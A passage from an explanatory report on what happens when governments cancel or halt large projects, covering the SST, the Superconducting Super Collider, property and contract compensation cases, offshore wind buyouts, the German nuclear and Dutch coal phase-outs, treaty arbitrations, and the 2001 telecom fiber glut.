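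Maintaining equipment also preserves only part of a project. Summer's roughly 5,100 construction workers dispersed in 2017. The unfinished reactors are no longer listed in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Combined License Holders for New Reactors*, so a restart will need new federal approval. If demand from data centers weakens before 2028, Brookfield can still withdraw, which would leave Santee Cooper's customers repaying the debt from the first attempt without the $2.7 billion.

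## What happens when Congress cancels a project it funds?

Santee Cooper helped end the Summer project by refusing to pay for more of it. Congress usually funds projects one year at a time, so it can do the same every year. In 1971 it stopped funding the supersonic transport (SST), an airliner meant to fly faster than sound. In 1993 it cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator in Texas. Neither project had captive customers to charge, so most of the loss fell on federal taxpayers.

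### How the supersonic transport lost its majority

President John F. Kennedy announced the supersonic transport (SST) program in June 1963, the day after the airline Pan Am ordered Concordes, the supersonic airliners that Britain and France were developing together. According to *Advice and Dissent*, a book about scientists who advise governments, Kennedy's proposal used market estimates from the Stanford Research Institute, although the institute had found "no economic justification for an SST program".

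The government first planned to pay 75 percent of the development cost and later agreed to pay 90 percent. Boeing won the airframe contract in 1966 with a swing-wing design but switched to a fixed wing in 1968. By early 1971 the program had cost more than $800 million, and neither of its two planned prototypes had flown.

In *Congress and the supersonic transport, 1960-1971*, Bell (1974) traced the votes and sent questionnaires to nearly 400 current and former members of Congress. The table shows how support collapsed.

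| Vote | For the SST | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Senate, August 1966 | 58 | 31 |
| Senate, October 1967 | 54 | 19 |
| Senate, December 1969 | 58 | 22 |
| Senate, December 3, 1970 | 41 | 52 |
| House, December 8, 1970 | 213 | 174 |
| House, March 18, 1971 | 203 | 217 |
| Senate, May 19, 1971 | 37 | 58 |

The House and Senate disagreed over funding the SST in December 1970, and opponents in the Senate filibustered the whole transportation budget until Congress agreed to fund the project only through the end of March 1971. The House then voted to end the program, and on March 24 the Senate declined to restore the money. A stopgap law continued funding the Transportation Department's other programs at their existing rate but left out the SST.

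A change in House rules may have decided the outcome. In 1970 the plane's supporters twice used a procedural motion to avoid a direct roll call. By March 1971 members could demand a public record of votes on amendments, so they could no longer support the plane while claiming to oppose it.

Supporters of the supersonic transport (SST) promised 150,000 jobs, but the economist Wassily Leontief expected fewer than 3,000 in the near future. Treasury Secretary John Connally forecast a gain of up to $22 billion in foreign trade over 20 years. But Paul Volcker, a Treasury undersecretary, had written in 1970 that the SST would worsen the balance of payments unless a viable foreign competitor appeared. Opponents also argued that faster flights would lead Americans to spend more abroad.

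Environmentalists objected to the SST's sonic booms, airport noise and exhaust, which might damage the ozone layer. William Kellogg, an atmospheric scientist who testified for the SST, suggested describing a projected 10,000 extra skin cancers a year as one person in 20,000. Other supporters replied that two prototypes could not harm the environment. They also said the government would recover its money once Boeing had sold 300 planes, but those sales would create the large fleet that environmentalists feared.

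Bell concluded that neither cost nor environmental concerns alone would have defeated the SST. The Vietnam War was straining the budget, and most of the members who told him why they had turned against the plane cited its expense or more urgent needs, though many still liked the idea of it.

### What the government owed when it quit

American government contracts commonly allow termination for convenience, which lets the government end the work even if the contractor has done nothing wrong. The government pays for work already done and for reasonable closing costs, such as settling with suppliers, but not for the profit the contractor expected to make on the rest. If a government stops a private company's licensed project, the company has no such clause and may have to sue for compensation.

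The SST contracts were more generous. Boeing and General Electric, which was developing the engines, were paying part of the cost. If the government terminated the contracts for convenience, it had to refund their contributions, including what they had paid under three earlier contracts. It also had to terminate on those terms if it failed to provide money by a specified time. The companies therefore risked little of their own money if Congress canceled the project.

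The Federal Aviation Administration had been setting money aside for these refunds. In 1967 the House Appropriations Committee told it to spend the $54.2 million reserve on development instead, reasoning that the government would always pay its debts and was unlikely to cancel the project. GAO, Congress's audit office, ruled that spending the reserve this way would be lawful if the Senate agreed.

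Four years later, the *Second Supplemental Appropriations Act, 1971* provided $97.3 million to end the program and refund the contractors. Public Law 92-74 added $58.5 million to repay airlines that had contributed to development. The House voted 307 to 99 to accept the Senate's termination funds in that bill, according to Voteview, a database of congressional votes.

These payments weakened the government's financial reason to cancel. Senator Milton Young argued for continuing because the government had already spent two-thirds of the planned federal money, which implies that about $400 million remained. After paying $156 million to cancel, the government saved only about $250 million, though it also avoided any later request to help with production. In May 1971 the House voted to spend $85 million of proposed termination money on continuing the plane, but the Senate reversed the decision.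 The refunds shifted the companies' share of the loss to taxpayers but did not increase the total, because the companies had already spent the money.

### Why the Super Collider lost support

The collider would have accelerated protons around a 54-mile underground ring near Waxahachie, Texas, and smashed them together to look for new particles. The Department of Energy told Congress in 1987 that the collider would cost $5.3 billion and raised the estimate to $8.25 billion in 1991. In June 1993, GAO put the cost at more than $11 billion.

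Part of the increase came from annual funding limits, which GAO estimated would add $1.6 billion to $2.4 billion by stretching out construction. The added cost gave opponents a better reason to end the project.

Management was also a problem. In *Super Collider Is Over Budget and Behind Schedule* (February 1993), GAO projected that engineering and conventional construction would exceed their $1.25 billion budget by $630 million. The department had hoped for $1.7 billion in outside contributions but warned that it might get only about $400 million.

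Supporters had a strong scientific case. The collider was very likely to find the Higgs boson, a particle physicists had predicted but never observed, and no other existing or planned accelerator would have matched it. But physicists were divided. James Krumhansl, who studied solids and liquids, had told Congress in 1987 that the machine would cost too much.

*Big Science and the Large Hadron Collider* (2011) points out that the end of the Cold War had also removed much of the prestige motive for large scientific projects, just as Congress was trying to cut the deficit. The Superconducting Super Collider narrowly survived an attempt to cancel it in 1992. In October 1993 the House rejected it by 282 votes to 143, and the Senate gave way. About $2 billion had gone into the project. The Department of Energy's *FY 1995 Congressional Budget Request* describes it as about 20 percent complete in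 July 1993, with completion delayed to 2002.

### Closing down the collider

Congress provided $640 million for an orderly shutdown, and the department had another $95 million left over. Officials first guessed that the shutdown might cost $1.1 billion. By March 1994 they expected to spend $568 million, excluding any settlement with Texas, as GAO's *Federal Research* (1994) shows:

| Shutdown cost | Amount |
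|---|---|
| Closing subcontracts | $173 million |
| Severance | $78 million |
| Restoring the site | $25 million |
| Administration, security, disposal of property, contingency and other costs | $292 million |

A month earlier, the figure for site restoration alone was $110 million. The department replaced the engineering contractor, which had planned to refill the tunnel although consultants advised that letting it fill with water would be better and cheaper.

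The department reviewed 1,278 subcontracts and ended all but two, which were cheaper to finish. One of these, worth $3.1 million, needed another $544,000 to complete but would have cost $632,000 to cancel. Finishing the whole collider would have taken about another $9 billion, while closing it cost $568 million. Finishing therefore made sense only if the completed machine was worth more than about $8.4 billion, which was hard to judge because nobody had a reliable way to put a price on discovering the Higgs boson.

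### The people who lost their jobs

Eligible collider workers received 60 days' pay, a $15,000 allowance and continued life and health insurance. The department offered this package to the main contractors' staff and later to workers at three companies' magnet factories, but did not plan to extend it to other subcontractors. Even if it paid only for the $15,000 allowances, $78 million could have covered at most about 5,200 people.

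Physicists had planned their careers around the canceled experiment, and severance pay could not make up for losing it. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a law article about the risks of particle colliders, argues that no other aborted experiment did more lasting harm to the profession.

The effect of canceling the SST on employment is hard to separate from that of a wider slump. Boeing had already cut its Seattle workforce from 101,000 in 1968 to 55,000 by the end of 1970, when the SST accounted for only 4,800 jobs there. *The Space Shuttle Decision*, a history published online by the National Space Society, attributes Boeing's layoffs partly to a downturn in civil aviation. The cancellation hurt workers who had few other jobs available to them, but continuing the project would have saved only a small fraction of the jobs lost.

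### What Texas got back

Texas had agreed to contribute $1 billion to the collider. By GAO's count, the state had paid $279 million by the end of fiscal 1993, plus land and services. Texas claimed a refund of $539 million. The Department of Energy accepted that the state had invested about $500 million, according to GAO's *Texas's Collider Claim* (1994).

Texas and the federal government signed a settlement in November 1994. American Banker's *Texas to get $720 million from U.S. under settlement accord for collider* reports that Texas would receive $145 million in cash, $510 million in land, buildings and equipment, and a $65 million grant toward a cancer-treatment center that would use the collider's first-stage accelerator. In return, Texas dropped its legal claims.

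The headline value exceeded Texas's claim, but most of it was property built for the canceled machine. The cash and grant came to $210 million, or 39 percent of what Texas had asked for, and the state could not use the grant to repay its debts. Texas had issued $500 million of bonds and still had about $100 million of the proceeds. The cash and the unspent proceeds were nearly enough to pay off the half of the bonds that were to be repaid from lease payments. Ignoring interest and earlier repayments, Texas taxpayers were left with roughly $250 million of general debt.

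The property was hard to reuse. The department received about 80 unsolicited suggestions, including centers for superconductivity and high-performance computing, and a broker later put the site on the market. The movable equipment was more useful. The Department of Energy was making most of its remaining share available to its other programs, according to its *FY 1996 Congressional Budget Request*. In *A Vision for High Energy Physics*, Kamon, Lopez and colleagues proposed installing a ring of the collider's magnets in an existing tunnel at Fermilab, a laboratory near Chicago, but Fermilab never built it. *The Quest for Understanding* (2024) proposes reviving the collider itself in an upgraded version based on newer magnets.

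Technical knowledge can be easier to salvage than a site. Researchers developed a new superconducting magnet for ISABELLE, a New York collider cancelled in 1983. Almost every later collider of this kind has used the magnet's design, according to *How hadron collider experiments contributed to the development of QCD* (2018).

### Did the money already spent protect either project?

By April 1992, Congress had provided about $1.3 billion for the Superconducting Super Collider. GAO testified that month that as the investment grew, continued funding would become more likely, even if costs rose and other countries did not help. Congress cancelled the project 18 months later.

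The SST's history shows why the prediction was reasonable but unreliable. Several members told Bell they had switched to supporting the plane because so much money had already gone into it. One, William Whitehurst of Virginia, thought it foolish to stop four-fifths of the way through. Others switched to opposing it because they did not want to throw good money after bad. The economist Paul Samuelson told senators that if wasting $800 million was a reason to continue, wasting $1.8 billion would be an even better one. Heavy spending usually came with higher estimates of the remaining cost, so both sides could use it in their arguments.

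Two cancelled projects cannot show how often sunk costs save others, so Concorde, which survived, is a useful comparison. Mary Goldring, an editor at The Economist, told Congress in 1970 that Britain would have quit years earlier if it had considered only cost-effectiveness. It stayed because leaving would have meant breaking a treaty with France, losing face and losing 60,000 jobs. A treaty partner may protect a project better than money already spent. The collider had no comparable commitment from abroad, although GAO had urged the government to obtain one.

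### What happened abroad

Britain and France continued with Concorde, as American supporters of the SST had predicted, and it carried passengers from 1976 to 2003. The supporters had also argued that U.S. airlines would have to buy a foreign one, but only the British and French national airlines bought Concorde. By Bell's figures, it burned more than six times as much fuel per passenger-mile as a full Boeing 747.

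Private investors did not rescue the American plane either. Days after the Senate vote, Aviation Week (1971) reported that alternative financing looked unlikely. NASA and manufacturers started another supersonic program in 1990, but it ended after Boeing decided there was no ready market, according to the Los Angeles Times (1999). Supersonic travel made little commercial sense anywhere, so the American halt did not send a thriving industry overseas.

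Collider physics moved to Europe because governments there still wanted to pay for it. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, went ahead with the Large Hadron Collider, which had about a third of the Texas collider's planned energy, and its scientists found the Higgs boson in 2012. In 1994 an American advisory panel recommended joining the project, and in 1997 the Department of Energy recommended contributing more than $531 million. That was about 6 percent of what finishing the Texas collider would have cost, and it let American physicists take part in the work without a machine at home.

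## When must a government compensate the owner of a project it halts?

Boeing and General Electric got back what they had spent on the supersonic transport because their contracts entitled them to a refund. A company that builds its own pipeline or power plant usually has no such clause to protect it when a government stops the project. It may still have a constitutional right to its property, or a contract with the government on a related matter. If the company is foreign, an investment treaty may let it take the government to international arbitration.

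| Legal route | What the owner must prove | Usual measure of damages |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional right to property | The government took the property, or restricted it so severely that it must pay | Fair market value of what the owner lost |
| Contract with the government | The government made a binding promise and broke it | A refund, money spent in reliance on the promise, or lost profit |
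| Investment treaty | A treaty covers the investment, and the government expropriated it or treated the investor unfairly | Market value, often estimated from forecast profits |

The measure of compensation can matter as much to the owner as winning the case. Suppose a developer pays a government $100 million for an offshore lease and spends another $200 million on development, and the project is worth $500 million when the government halts it. The developer would receive $100 million from a refund of the lease payment, $300 million from repayment of all its spending, or $500 million from an award of market value. If the project's value had already fallen to $50 million before the halt, the refund would be twice the market value.

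### When is a halt a taking?

The Fifth Amendment to the U.S. Constitution forbids the government from taking private property for public use without "just compensation". If the government seizes land for a road, it must pay. The Congressional Research Service's *The Takings Clause of the Constitution* explains that if the government leaves the owner in possession but restricts what the owner may do with the property, courts must first decide whether the government owes anything. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote in 1922 that a regulation becomes a taking if it "goes too far", and courts have disputed where that limit lies ever since.

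Compensation is automatic when a government physically invades a property or when a rule destroys all economically viable use of it, according to *State courts struggle to apply Penn Central test to regulatory takings* (Blevins, 2025), an article from a law firm that represents property owners. A halted project seldom fits either description because the owner can normally still use the site for something else.

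Most claims therefore fall under the test from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978). The city had refused to let the owner of Grand Central Terminal build an office tower on top of the station. Courts using the test weigh three factors:

- the economic impact on the owner;
- how far the rule interferes with "distinct investment-backed expectations";
- the character of the government's action, such as whether it resembles a physical invasion or adjusts burdens across the public.

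The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the station's owner because it could still run the station and earn a reasonable return. The Court also cited older cases in which owners had lost 75 percent or more of a property's value without compensation. If a company had spent $1 billion on a half-built plant and a ban left it with a site and equipment worth $300 million, the 70 percent loss would probably not be enough by itself to require compensation, given those cases.

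The court gave no formula for combining the factors, and FindLaw's *Regulatory Takings* describes the inquiry as essentially ad hoc. In practice the government almost always wins, according to the encyclopedia article *Regulatory takings in the United States*. Long Island's utility never had to bring a takings claim over Shoreham, because the settlement made its customers pay.

### When the government breaks its own promise

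Companies have done better when they had a contract. In the 1980s many American savings institutions were failing, and federal regulators did not have enough money to pay off all the depositors. The regulators used favorable accounting to persuade healthier institutions to take over failing ones. A buyer could count "goodwill", roughly the amount by which the failed institution's debts exceeded its assets, toward the capital that regulators required it to hold. In 1989 Congress restricted this practice, which left several buyers with too little capital. Regulators seized two of the three that brought the leading case, *United States v. Winstar* (1996).

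The Supreme Court held the government liable for breach of contract. According to the main opinion, regulators had promised to bear the loss if the law changed, not to keep the law unchanged. Congress could change the law, but the government had to pay damages to the companies it had made promises to. The buyers then spent years in lower courts arguing over the amount, since it is hard to prove what a bank would have earned under rules that no longer exist.

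Asking for a refund avoids that difficulty. The Oil & Gas Journal's *High court upholds damages due oil firms for voided leases* (2000) reports that Mobil and Marathon each paid more than $78 million in 1981 for leases off North Carolina. The leases let them look for oil only if they obtained further permits. Congress later passed the Outer Banks Protection Act, which delayed approval of their exploration plan, according to ELR's *Mobil Oil Exploration & Producing SE, Inc. v. United States*. The companies asked for their $156 million back and won in the Supreme Court by eight votes to one.

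In *Mobil Oil Exploration & Producing Southeast, Inc. v. United States*, the government argued that the companies might never have received the permits anyway, partly because North Carolina objected to the drilling. Justice Breyer answered that the companies had paid for a fair chance to seek permission. He compared them to someone who buys a lottery ticket that never arrives and can get the money back without proving that the ticket would have won.

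When the case returned to a lower court, the government argued that the refund should be smaller because falling oil and gas prices had made the leases less valuable. The court rejected this argument too. But contract claims against the federal government generally earn no interest, and consumer prices had nearly doubled since 1981, so after inflation the refund was worth only a little more than half of the original payments.

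Both cases depended on a promise the government had made in exchange for something. A company that holds only a building permit usually has no such promise and would have to rely on *Penn Central* instead.

### Offshore wind: injunctions and buyouts

The Trump administration's campaign against offshore wind led to two kinds of outcome, depending on whether a project was already under construction.

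In April 2025 the Interior Department ordered the Norwegian company Equinor to stop building Empire Wind off New York, and lifted the order about a month later. In August the department stopped Revolution Wind, a project off Rhode Island that was about 80 percent complete. A federal judge let work resume in September. In December Interior suspended five projects at once, including these two, on national security grounds. By early February 2026, federal judges had issued injunctions that allowed all five to continue while the lawsuits went on.

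An injunction protects the value of the project, which is usually far more than an owner could expect from a takings claim. To get one, the owner has to persuade a judge that the government probably acted unlawfully, for example by failing to justify its order. A carefully reasoned order, or an act of Congress, would be harder to block. An injunction also doesn't repay the cost of the delay.

The administration offered developers money to give up leases where construction had not begun. In June 2026 it agreed to pay Invenergy $765 million for four leases off New York, California and New England, on the condition that the company invest in American oil and gas, according to Law360's *US Pays Energy Co. $765M To Give Up Offshore Wind Leases*. Duke Energy accepted $129 million for its North Carolina lease, a sum that Tamborrino (2026) described as a partial reimbursement in *Interior notches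 new offshore wind settlement in Carolinas*. By early July the buyouts had ended nine planned wind farms at a cost of $2.7 billion, according to Patteson (2026) in *Trump administration spending nearly $3 billion to kill offshore wind projects*. A $1.2 billion deal in August brought the total to nearly $4 billion, according to Seattle DJC's *Buybacks of offshore wind leases now total $4B* (2026).

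The *Mobil* decision gives the administration a partial defense. The government had sold these leases and might have owed the developers a refund if it refused to consider their plans fairly. Refunding the price of a lease also leaves taxpayers roughly where they would have been without the sale, apart from interest.

But the developers had not won such a ruling, and some of them might have abandoned their projects anyway as costs rose. If so, the government paid more for the leases than they were worth. Roll Call's *New critique of offshore wind clawbacks* (2026) also reported criticism that the alternative investments had yet to show any return. Schuler's *New York Leads Lawsuits Challenging $1.4 Billion Offshore Wind Buyouts* (2026) reports that New York and other states filed two lawsuits on September 22, 2026, against agreements worth about $1.4 billion, which would redirect the money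 toward liquefied natural gas. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Files Lawsuits Challenging Illegal Offshore Wind Buyouts* (2026) calls the buyouts illegal. If the states win, the question will be whether a government may pay for a halt when no court has ordered it to pay.

### What Germany paid for its nuclear exit

Germany's government agreed with the nuclear operators in 2000 to phase out their reactors, and a 2002 law put the agreement into effect. Each reactor received an allowance of electricity it could still generate, and operators could transfer allowances between reactors. In 2010 a new government extended the reactors' lives by an average of 12 years. After the Fukushima accident in Japan a few months later, the same government cancelled the extension, closed eight reactors and set fixed dates for shutting the rest by the end of 2022.

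E.ON, RWE and the Swedish state-owned company Vattenfall complained to the Federal Constitutional Court. In December 2016 it ruled that the phase-out was not an expropriation, because the state had not acquired the companies' property for itself. Germany could also withdraw most of the 2010 extension without paying. Two groups of losses did call for some remedy:

- RWE and Vattenfall could not use all of their 2002 allowances before the new closing dates.
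- Some companies had invested in their reactors after the 2010 extension, relying on a law that lasted only months.

The allowances were better protected than the extension because they came from a bargain. For instance, part of RWE's allowance had settled an earlier lawsuit over a reactor the company had been unable to run. The extension was a political decision for which the companies had given up much less.

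Parliament responded in 2018 with a law offering up to €1 billion. According to World Nuclear News' *Germany agrees compensation for nuclear phaseout*, the companies would have learned the exact amount only in 2023, and they first had to try to sell their unused allowances to other operators. In September 2020 the court found this law inadequate as well. The government settled in March 2021 for €2.428 billion.

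The table compares the settlement with the claims newspapers reported in 2016. RWE had not published a figure, so the amount shown for its claim is an outside estimate.

| Company | Reported claim | Settlement | Share of claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vattenfall | €4.7 billion | €1.425 billion | 30% |
| RWE | €6 billion | €880 million | 15% |
| E.ON | €8 billion | €42.5 million | 0.5% |
| EnBW | – | €80 million | – |

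Most of the compensation replaced revenue from electricity that Vattenfall and RWE could no longer generate, according to Greentech Media. E.ON and EnBW received payment only for investments made after the 2010 extension. E.ON had reported the largest claim, but it could use its allowances in its own reactors, so it lost little that the court protected.

Nuclear Engineering International reported that Vattenfall also agreed to drop a treaty arbitration it had started. Vattenfall was the only one of the four with such a claim, and it recovered the largest share. The treaty may have strengthened its bargaining position, but its unused allowances explain much of the difference. Clean Energy Wire reported that the environmental group BUND thought the price was much too high.

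### Why the Netherlands paid nothing for its coal ban

In December 2019 the Netherlands banned the use of coal to generate electricity, with different starting dates for different plants. Uniper, a German company, had spent about €1.6 billion on a coal plant in Rotterdam that officially opened in 2016. The plant could burn coal until the end of 2029. RWE owned two other plants. The law gave neither company any money, and both sued.

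In June 2025 the Hague Court of Appeal ruled that the Dutch state owed Uniper no compensation (Gerechtshof Den Haag, 2025). The European Convention on Human Rights requires a "fair balance" between the public interest and an owner's rights. Governments must normally pay if they deprive someone of property, but a rule that only regulates how property is used can be fair without compensation. The judges considered how severe the interference was, whether Uniper could have foreseen it when it invested, how much time the company had to adapt and whether the ban was effective.

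Uniper argued that the plant would be worthless without coal, so the ban amounted to expropriation. The court required Uniper to prove this and looked at the whole business, including a lease of more than 79 years on a well-connected industrial site. It also quoted Uniper's 2022 sustainability report, in which the company praised its coal sites' locations and infrastructure and mentioned plans to repurpose them. These statements to investors made it difficult for Uniper to argue in court that the site had no future.

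The court's view of what Uniper could have foreseen is more debatable. Before the company's final decision to build in April 2009, ministers had said that emissions from coal plants would eventually be incompatible with climate policy. They accepted new plants on condition that operators captured and stored the carbon dioxide, with the aim of doing so by around 2020. Uniper's predecessor had written in 2008 that full-scale capture should be feasible by then. The judges held that a large energy company should have expected some drastic measure if capture failed, even though nobody had mentioned a ban.

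But the same government had said it was open to investment in new coal plants and had issued the permits. The companies argued that the state had invited them to build, according to Mining Weekly's *Energy giants lose bid to win compensation for forced coal plant closures*. Uniper's 2008 letter had also made carbon capture conditional on pipelines and storage that Uniper could not provide alone. The ruling therefore left Uniper with the risk that a technology both sides were counting on would not become available.

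RWE's case over its Amer plant was weaker. The plant opened in 1993. By the time the ban took effect there in 2025, it ran entirely on biomass, after a conversion the state had supported with €2.3 billion. RWE had originally asked for €62 million because it could not return to coal when the biomass subsidy ended. In a separate judgment, the Gerechtshof Den Haag (2025) attributed that problem mainly to the end of the subsidy.

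Both companies had also brought treaty claims, which totaled €2.4 billion according to SOMO, a Dutch research group critical of such claims. The European Union's top court had ruled that EU companies may not use arbitration to bring these claims against EU governments. IISD's *High-profile coal phase-out intra-EU arbitration discontinued* (2024) reports that German courts applied that ruling to RWE, which dropped its case. Uniper withdrew its claim after the German government rescued and nationalized it in 2022.

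### Keystone XL and the treaty that had expired

The Canadian company TC Energy first applied in 2008 for a permit to run the Keystone XL oil pipeline across the U.S. border. President Obama rejected the project in 2015, and the company brought a claim under the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA). It dropped the claim in March 2017, on the same day the Trump administration granted a permit. On January 20, 2021, his first day in office, President Biden revoked the permit then in force.

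TC Energy claimed $15 billion. NAFTA required the United States to treat Canadian investors fairly and compensate them for expropriation, but a new agreement replaced it on July 1, 2020, less than seven months before the revocation. The new agreement let investors bring claims over older investments for another three years. The arbitrators had to decide whether NAFTA's obligations also continued to apply during that time.

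In ICSID's *TC Energy Corporation and TransCanada Pipelines Limited v. United States of America* (2024), the tribunal decided by two votes to one that the extra three years applied only to breaches committed before NAFTA ended. The majority reasoned that a government cannot breach an obligation that no longer binds it. The tribunal dismissed the case without considering whether the revocation was fair, and ordered TC Energy to pay about $1.5 million toward the arbitration and the US government's legal costs.

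The dissenting arbitrator, Henri Alvarez, pointed out that the text protected "legacy investments" and did not specify when the breach had to occur. He also quoted an email in which the lead American negotiator of the investment chapter wrote that "we intended the annex to cover measures in existence before AND after" the new agreement took effect. The majority gave the email no weight because the negotiator wrote it after the signing and did not share it with Canada or Mexico. That is a reasonable way to read a treaty, but it meant that TC Energy lost on this point despite the negotiator's account of what was intended.

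The claim was several times larger than the loss TC Energy recorded in 2021, a write-off of about C$2.2 billion after tax. The government of Alberta, which had invested in the pipeline, put its own loss at about C$1.3 billion. TC Energy's shareholders and Alberta's taxpayers therefore bore most of the cost.

### Rockhopper: an award of five times the purchase price

In August 2014 the British company Rockhopper paid about €36 million for companies that had applied to produce oil from the Ombrina Mare field in the Adriatic. Italy then banned drilling near its coast and refused the application. In 2022 arbitrators awarded Rockhopper €184 million plus €6.7 million for decommissioning, with interest, according to the case summary *Rockhopper Italia S.p.A., Rockhopper Mediterranean Ltd, and Rockhopper Exploration Plc*.

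The arbitrators found that Italy had violated the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign energy investors, by unlawfully expropriating the investment (IISD, *ICSID tribunal finds that Italy committed an unlawful expropriation*). They based the damages on what the field could have earned. This made the award about five times larger than under Mobil's approach, which would have returned Rockhopper's €36 million. Italy had left the treaty by the time Rockhopper sued, but the treaty protects existing investments for 20 years after a country leaves. TC Energy lost its case because NAFTA had no such clause.

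Rockhopper never collected the award in full. In June 2025 a review committee annulled it because one arbitrator had not disclosed a criminal conviction in Italy that was later overturned, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains. The committee did not decide whether Italy's ban was lawful. Rockhopper had bought insurance against annulment eight months earlier, which entitled it to €31 million, nearly what it had paid for the companies. It has since filed the claim again, according to IISD's *Rockhopper Launches New ICSID Arbitration After Award Annulment* (2026), and a new panel will hear it.

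### Do possible claims stop governments from acting?

Critics of investment treaties worry about "regulatory chill", in which governments drop or weaken policies for fear of having to pay compensation. A claim can have this effect even if it would probably fail. A government that sees a 20 percent chance of losing a $15 billion case faces an expected cost of $3 billion, and a finance minister may dislike the uncertainty even more. Tienhaara (2024) argues in *Keystone XL* that climate policies still need protection from such claims, although the United States won that case on what Tienhaara calls a technicality.

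These cases offer little evidence that compensation claims prevent halts altogether. Germany closed its reactors while the lawsuits were running, the Netherlands kept its coal ban, and Biden revoked a permit whose owner had sued once before. But a list of court cases leaves out governments that gave up a policy for fear of being sued, so it understates the effect of claims.

The debate on the Dutch coal ban offers better evidence that legal risk shapes how governments halt projects. The minister told parliament that the transition periods were compensation "in kind", and that the plants needed some alternative way to operate because otherwise the law would in a sense be expropriation. Uniper got a ten-year transition period instead of money, which cost the treasury nothing but let its plant keep emitting carbon dioxide.

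Defenders of compensation reply that investors will not build if a government can wipe out their investment without paying for it. The Civitas Institute, a think tank in Texas, argues that a company hurt once by uncompensated regulation will not repeat the investment, and that others will learn from its loss. Critics of disallowing reactor costs had the same fear, but Lyon and Mayo found that most other utilities kept investing. Those utilities, however, had a legal duty to serve their customers, while an oil or wind company can invest in another country instead.

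Full compensation encourages companies to ignore warnings that a project may be banned. Suppose a plant costs $100 million and would be worth $130 million, but there is a 40 percent chance that the government will have good reason to ban it and leave it worthless. On average the plant is worth 0.6 × $130 million = $78 million, less than it costs, so nobody should build it. If the government guarantees a refund of the cost, the company can expect $78 million + 0.4 × $100 million = $118 million, so it builds, and taxpayers pay the extra $40 million on average.

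Paying no compensation creates the opposite risk, that companies won't build worthwhile projects. If the real chance of a justified ban is only 10 percent, the plant is worth $117 million on average and the company should build it. But it may not if it suspects that politicians will halt projects more often than they should because they can do so without paying.

Basing compensation on what an investor could have foreseen is a sensible compromise between these errors, since companies bear the known risks and governments pay for surprises. It works only if courts require reasonably specific warnings before holding a risk against an owner. Under the looser Dutch approach, almost any official statement of concern might count against an owner, including one who built a data center after politicians had begun to discuss a pause.

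## Who lost money on the unused fiber of 2001?

Shareholders, lenders and equipment suppliers bore most of the loss on the unused fiber. In the late 1990s, telecom companies laid far more long-distance optical fiber than they could use, and most of the new builders went bankrupt. Construction collapsed in 2001 because investors stopped funding it, not because a government or court ordered a halt, so the builders had no cancelled permit or broken promise to sue over. In contrast, customers and taxpayers covered most of the cost of America's cancelled reactors.

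### How the glut arose

Optical fiber is a thin strand of glass that carries data as pulses of light. *Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001* (Hogendorn, 2004) counted seven American long-distance networks in 1996, some of them still small, and 19 in 2001. Their combined routes grew from about 104,000 miles to 396,000.

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened local telephone markets to competition, which gave new carriers more potential customers for long-distance capacity. Entering the business was also cheap, because a carrier could avoid digging its own trench by leasing unused strands from a rival, or space in the rival's conduit (the buried pipe that protects the cable), typically for 20 years. Carriers also swapped access to each other's routes. By Hogendorn's figures, leases and swaps supplied 62 percent of the route miles that networks added between 1996 and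 2001.

The carriers justified this expansion by claiming that Internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut* (Dreazen, Wall Street Journal, 2002) traced the claim to UUNet, a subsidiary of the telephone company WorldCom. The Commerce Department repeated the figure in 1998 with WorldCom as its only source. Odlyzko (2010) explained in *historical query concerning the Internet bubble* that UUNet's executives had mostly been talking about the capacity of their own network, not traffic on the whole Internet.

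Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician then at AT&T, showed during the boom that the claim was absurd. Traffic that doubles every three months grows 16-fold in a year and almost 17 million-fold in six years. In *Internet growth*, he calculated that such growth from the end of 1994 would have required every Internet user to receive about 1.5 million bits per second around the clock by the end of 2000. Most users had modems that could receive at most 28,000 bits per second. Actual traffic was roughly doubling each year.

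Even that rate applied only to the Internet, which used about 10 percent of long-distance bandwidth at the end of 1997. Telephone calls used 45 percent and were growing by 10 percent a year, while private data lines used another 45 percent and were growing by 40 percent. Over four years, total demand would therefore grow by a factor of

0.45 × 1.1⁴ + 0.45 × 1.4⁴ + 0.10 × 2⁴ ≈ 0.66 + 1.73 + 1.60 ≈ 4.

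Odlyzko's *What caused the telecom crash* also puts actual growth in demand at about fourfold. Over the same period, carriers increased the miles of long-distance fiber fivefold, and new equipment multiplied each strand's capacity by about 100 by letting it carry many colors of light at once. Potential capacity therefore rose about 500-fold. If Internet traffic really had grown 16-fold a year, demand would have risen more than 6,500-fold and the new networks would have been much too small.

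Global Crossing, which built undersea cables, had a realistic traffic forecast, but this did not protect it from competitors' inflated ones. According to *The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble* (Odlyzko, 2023), the company planned for traffic to double each year. But its managers also expected rivals to have trouble getting undersea fiber, cable-laying ships and permits. Competitors who believed the inflated forecasts got all three, and Global Crossing made its own position worse by expanding on land.

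*Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003), a history published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, puts more weight on the upheaval in technology and regulation, which made the future of the market highly uncertain. That uncertainty explains why investors were willing to believe large numbers, but it is less of an excuse for believing this particular number, because anyone could have checked it against the speed of a modem.

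### How much of the fiber was idle?

Deseret News' *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines* reported in June 2001 that companies had spent $35 billion in two years to lay 100 million miles of fiber worldwide, and that only 5 percent of the fiber in the ground was active. Dreazen gave a figure of 2.7 percent for the United States in 2002. According to Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery*, the research firm TeleGeography estimated that carriers were using 10 percent of their strands and only 10 percent of the available channels on those, which works out to 1 percent of potential capacity.

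These percentages exaggerate the waste, because a carrier that used 5 percent of its strands had wasted much less than 95 percent of its money. Most of the cost of a route is the digging and the right to cross other people's land, so a carrier that has already opened a trench can add spare strands cheaply, and some cables held 432. Carriers could also wait to buy the lasers and amplifiers that "light" a strand until they had traffic for it.

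Some idle capacity is normal even on lit fiber. *Data Networks are Lightly Utilized, and will Stay that Way* (Odlyzko, 2003) found that Internet backbones ran at 10 to 15 percent of capacity, partly because carriers have to add capacity in large steps and leave room for growth.

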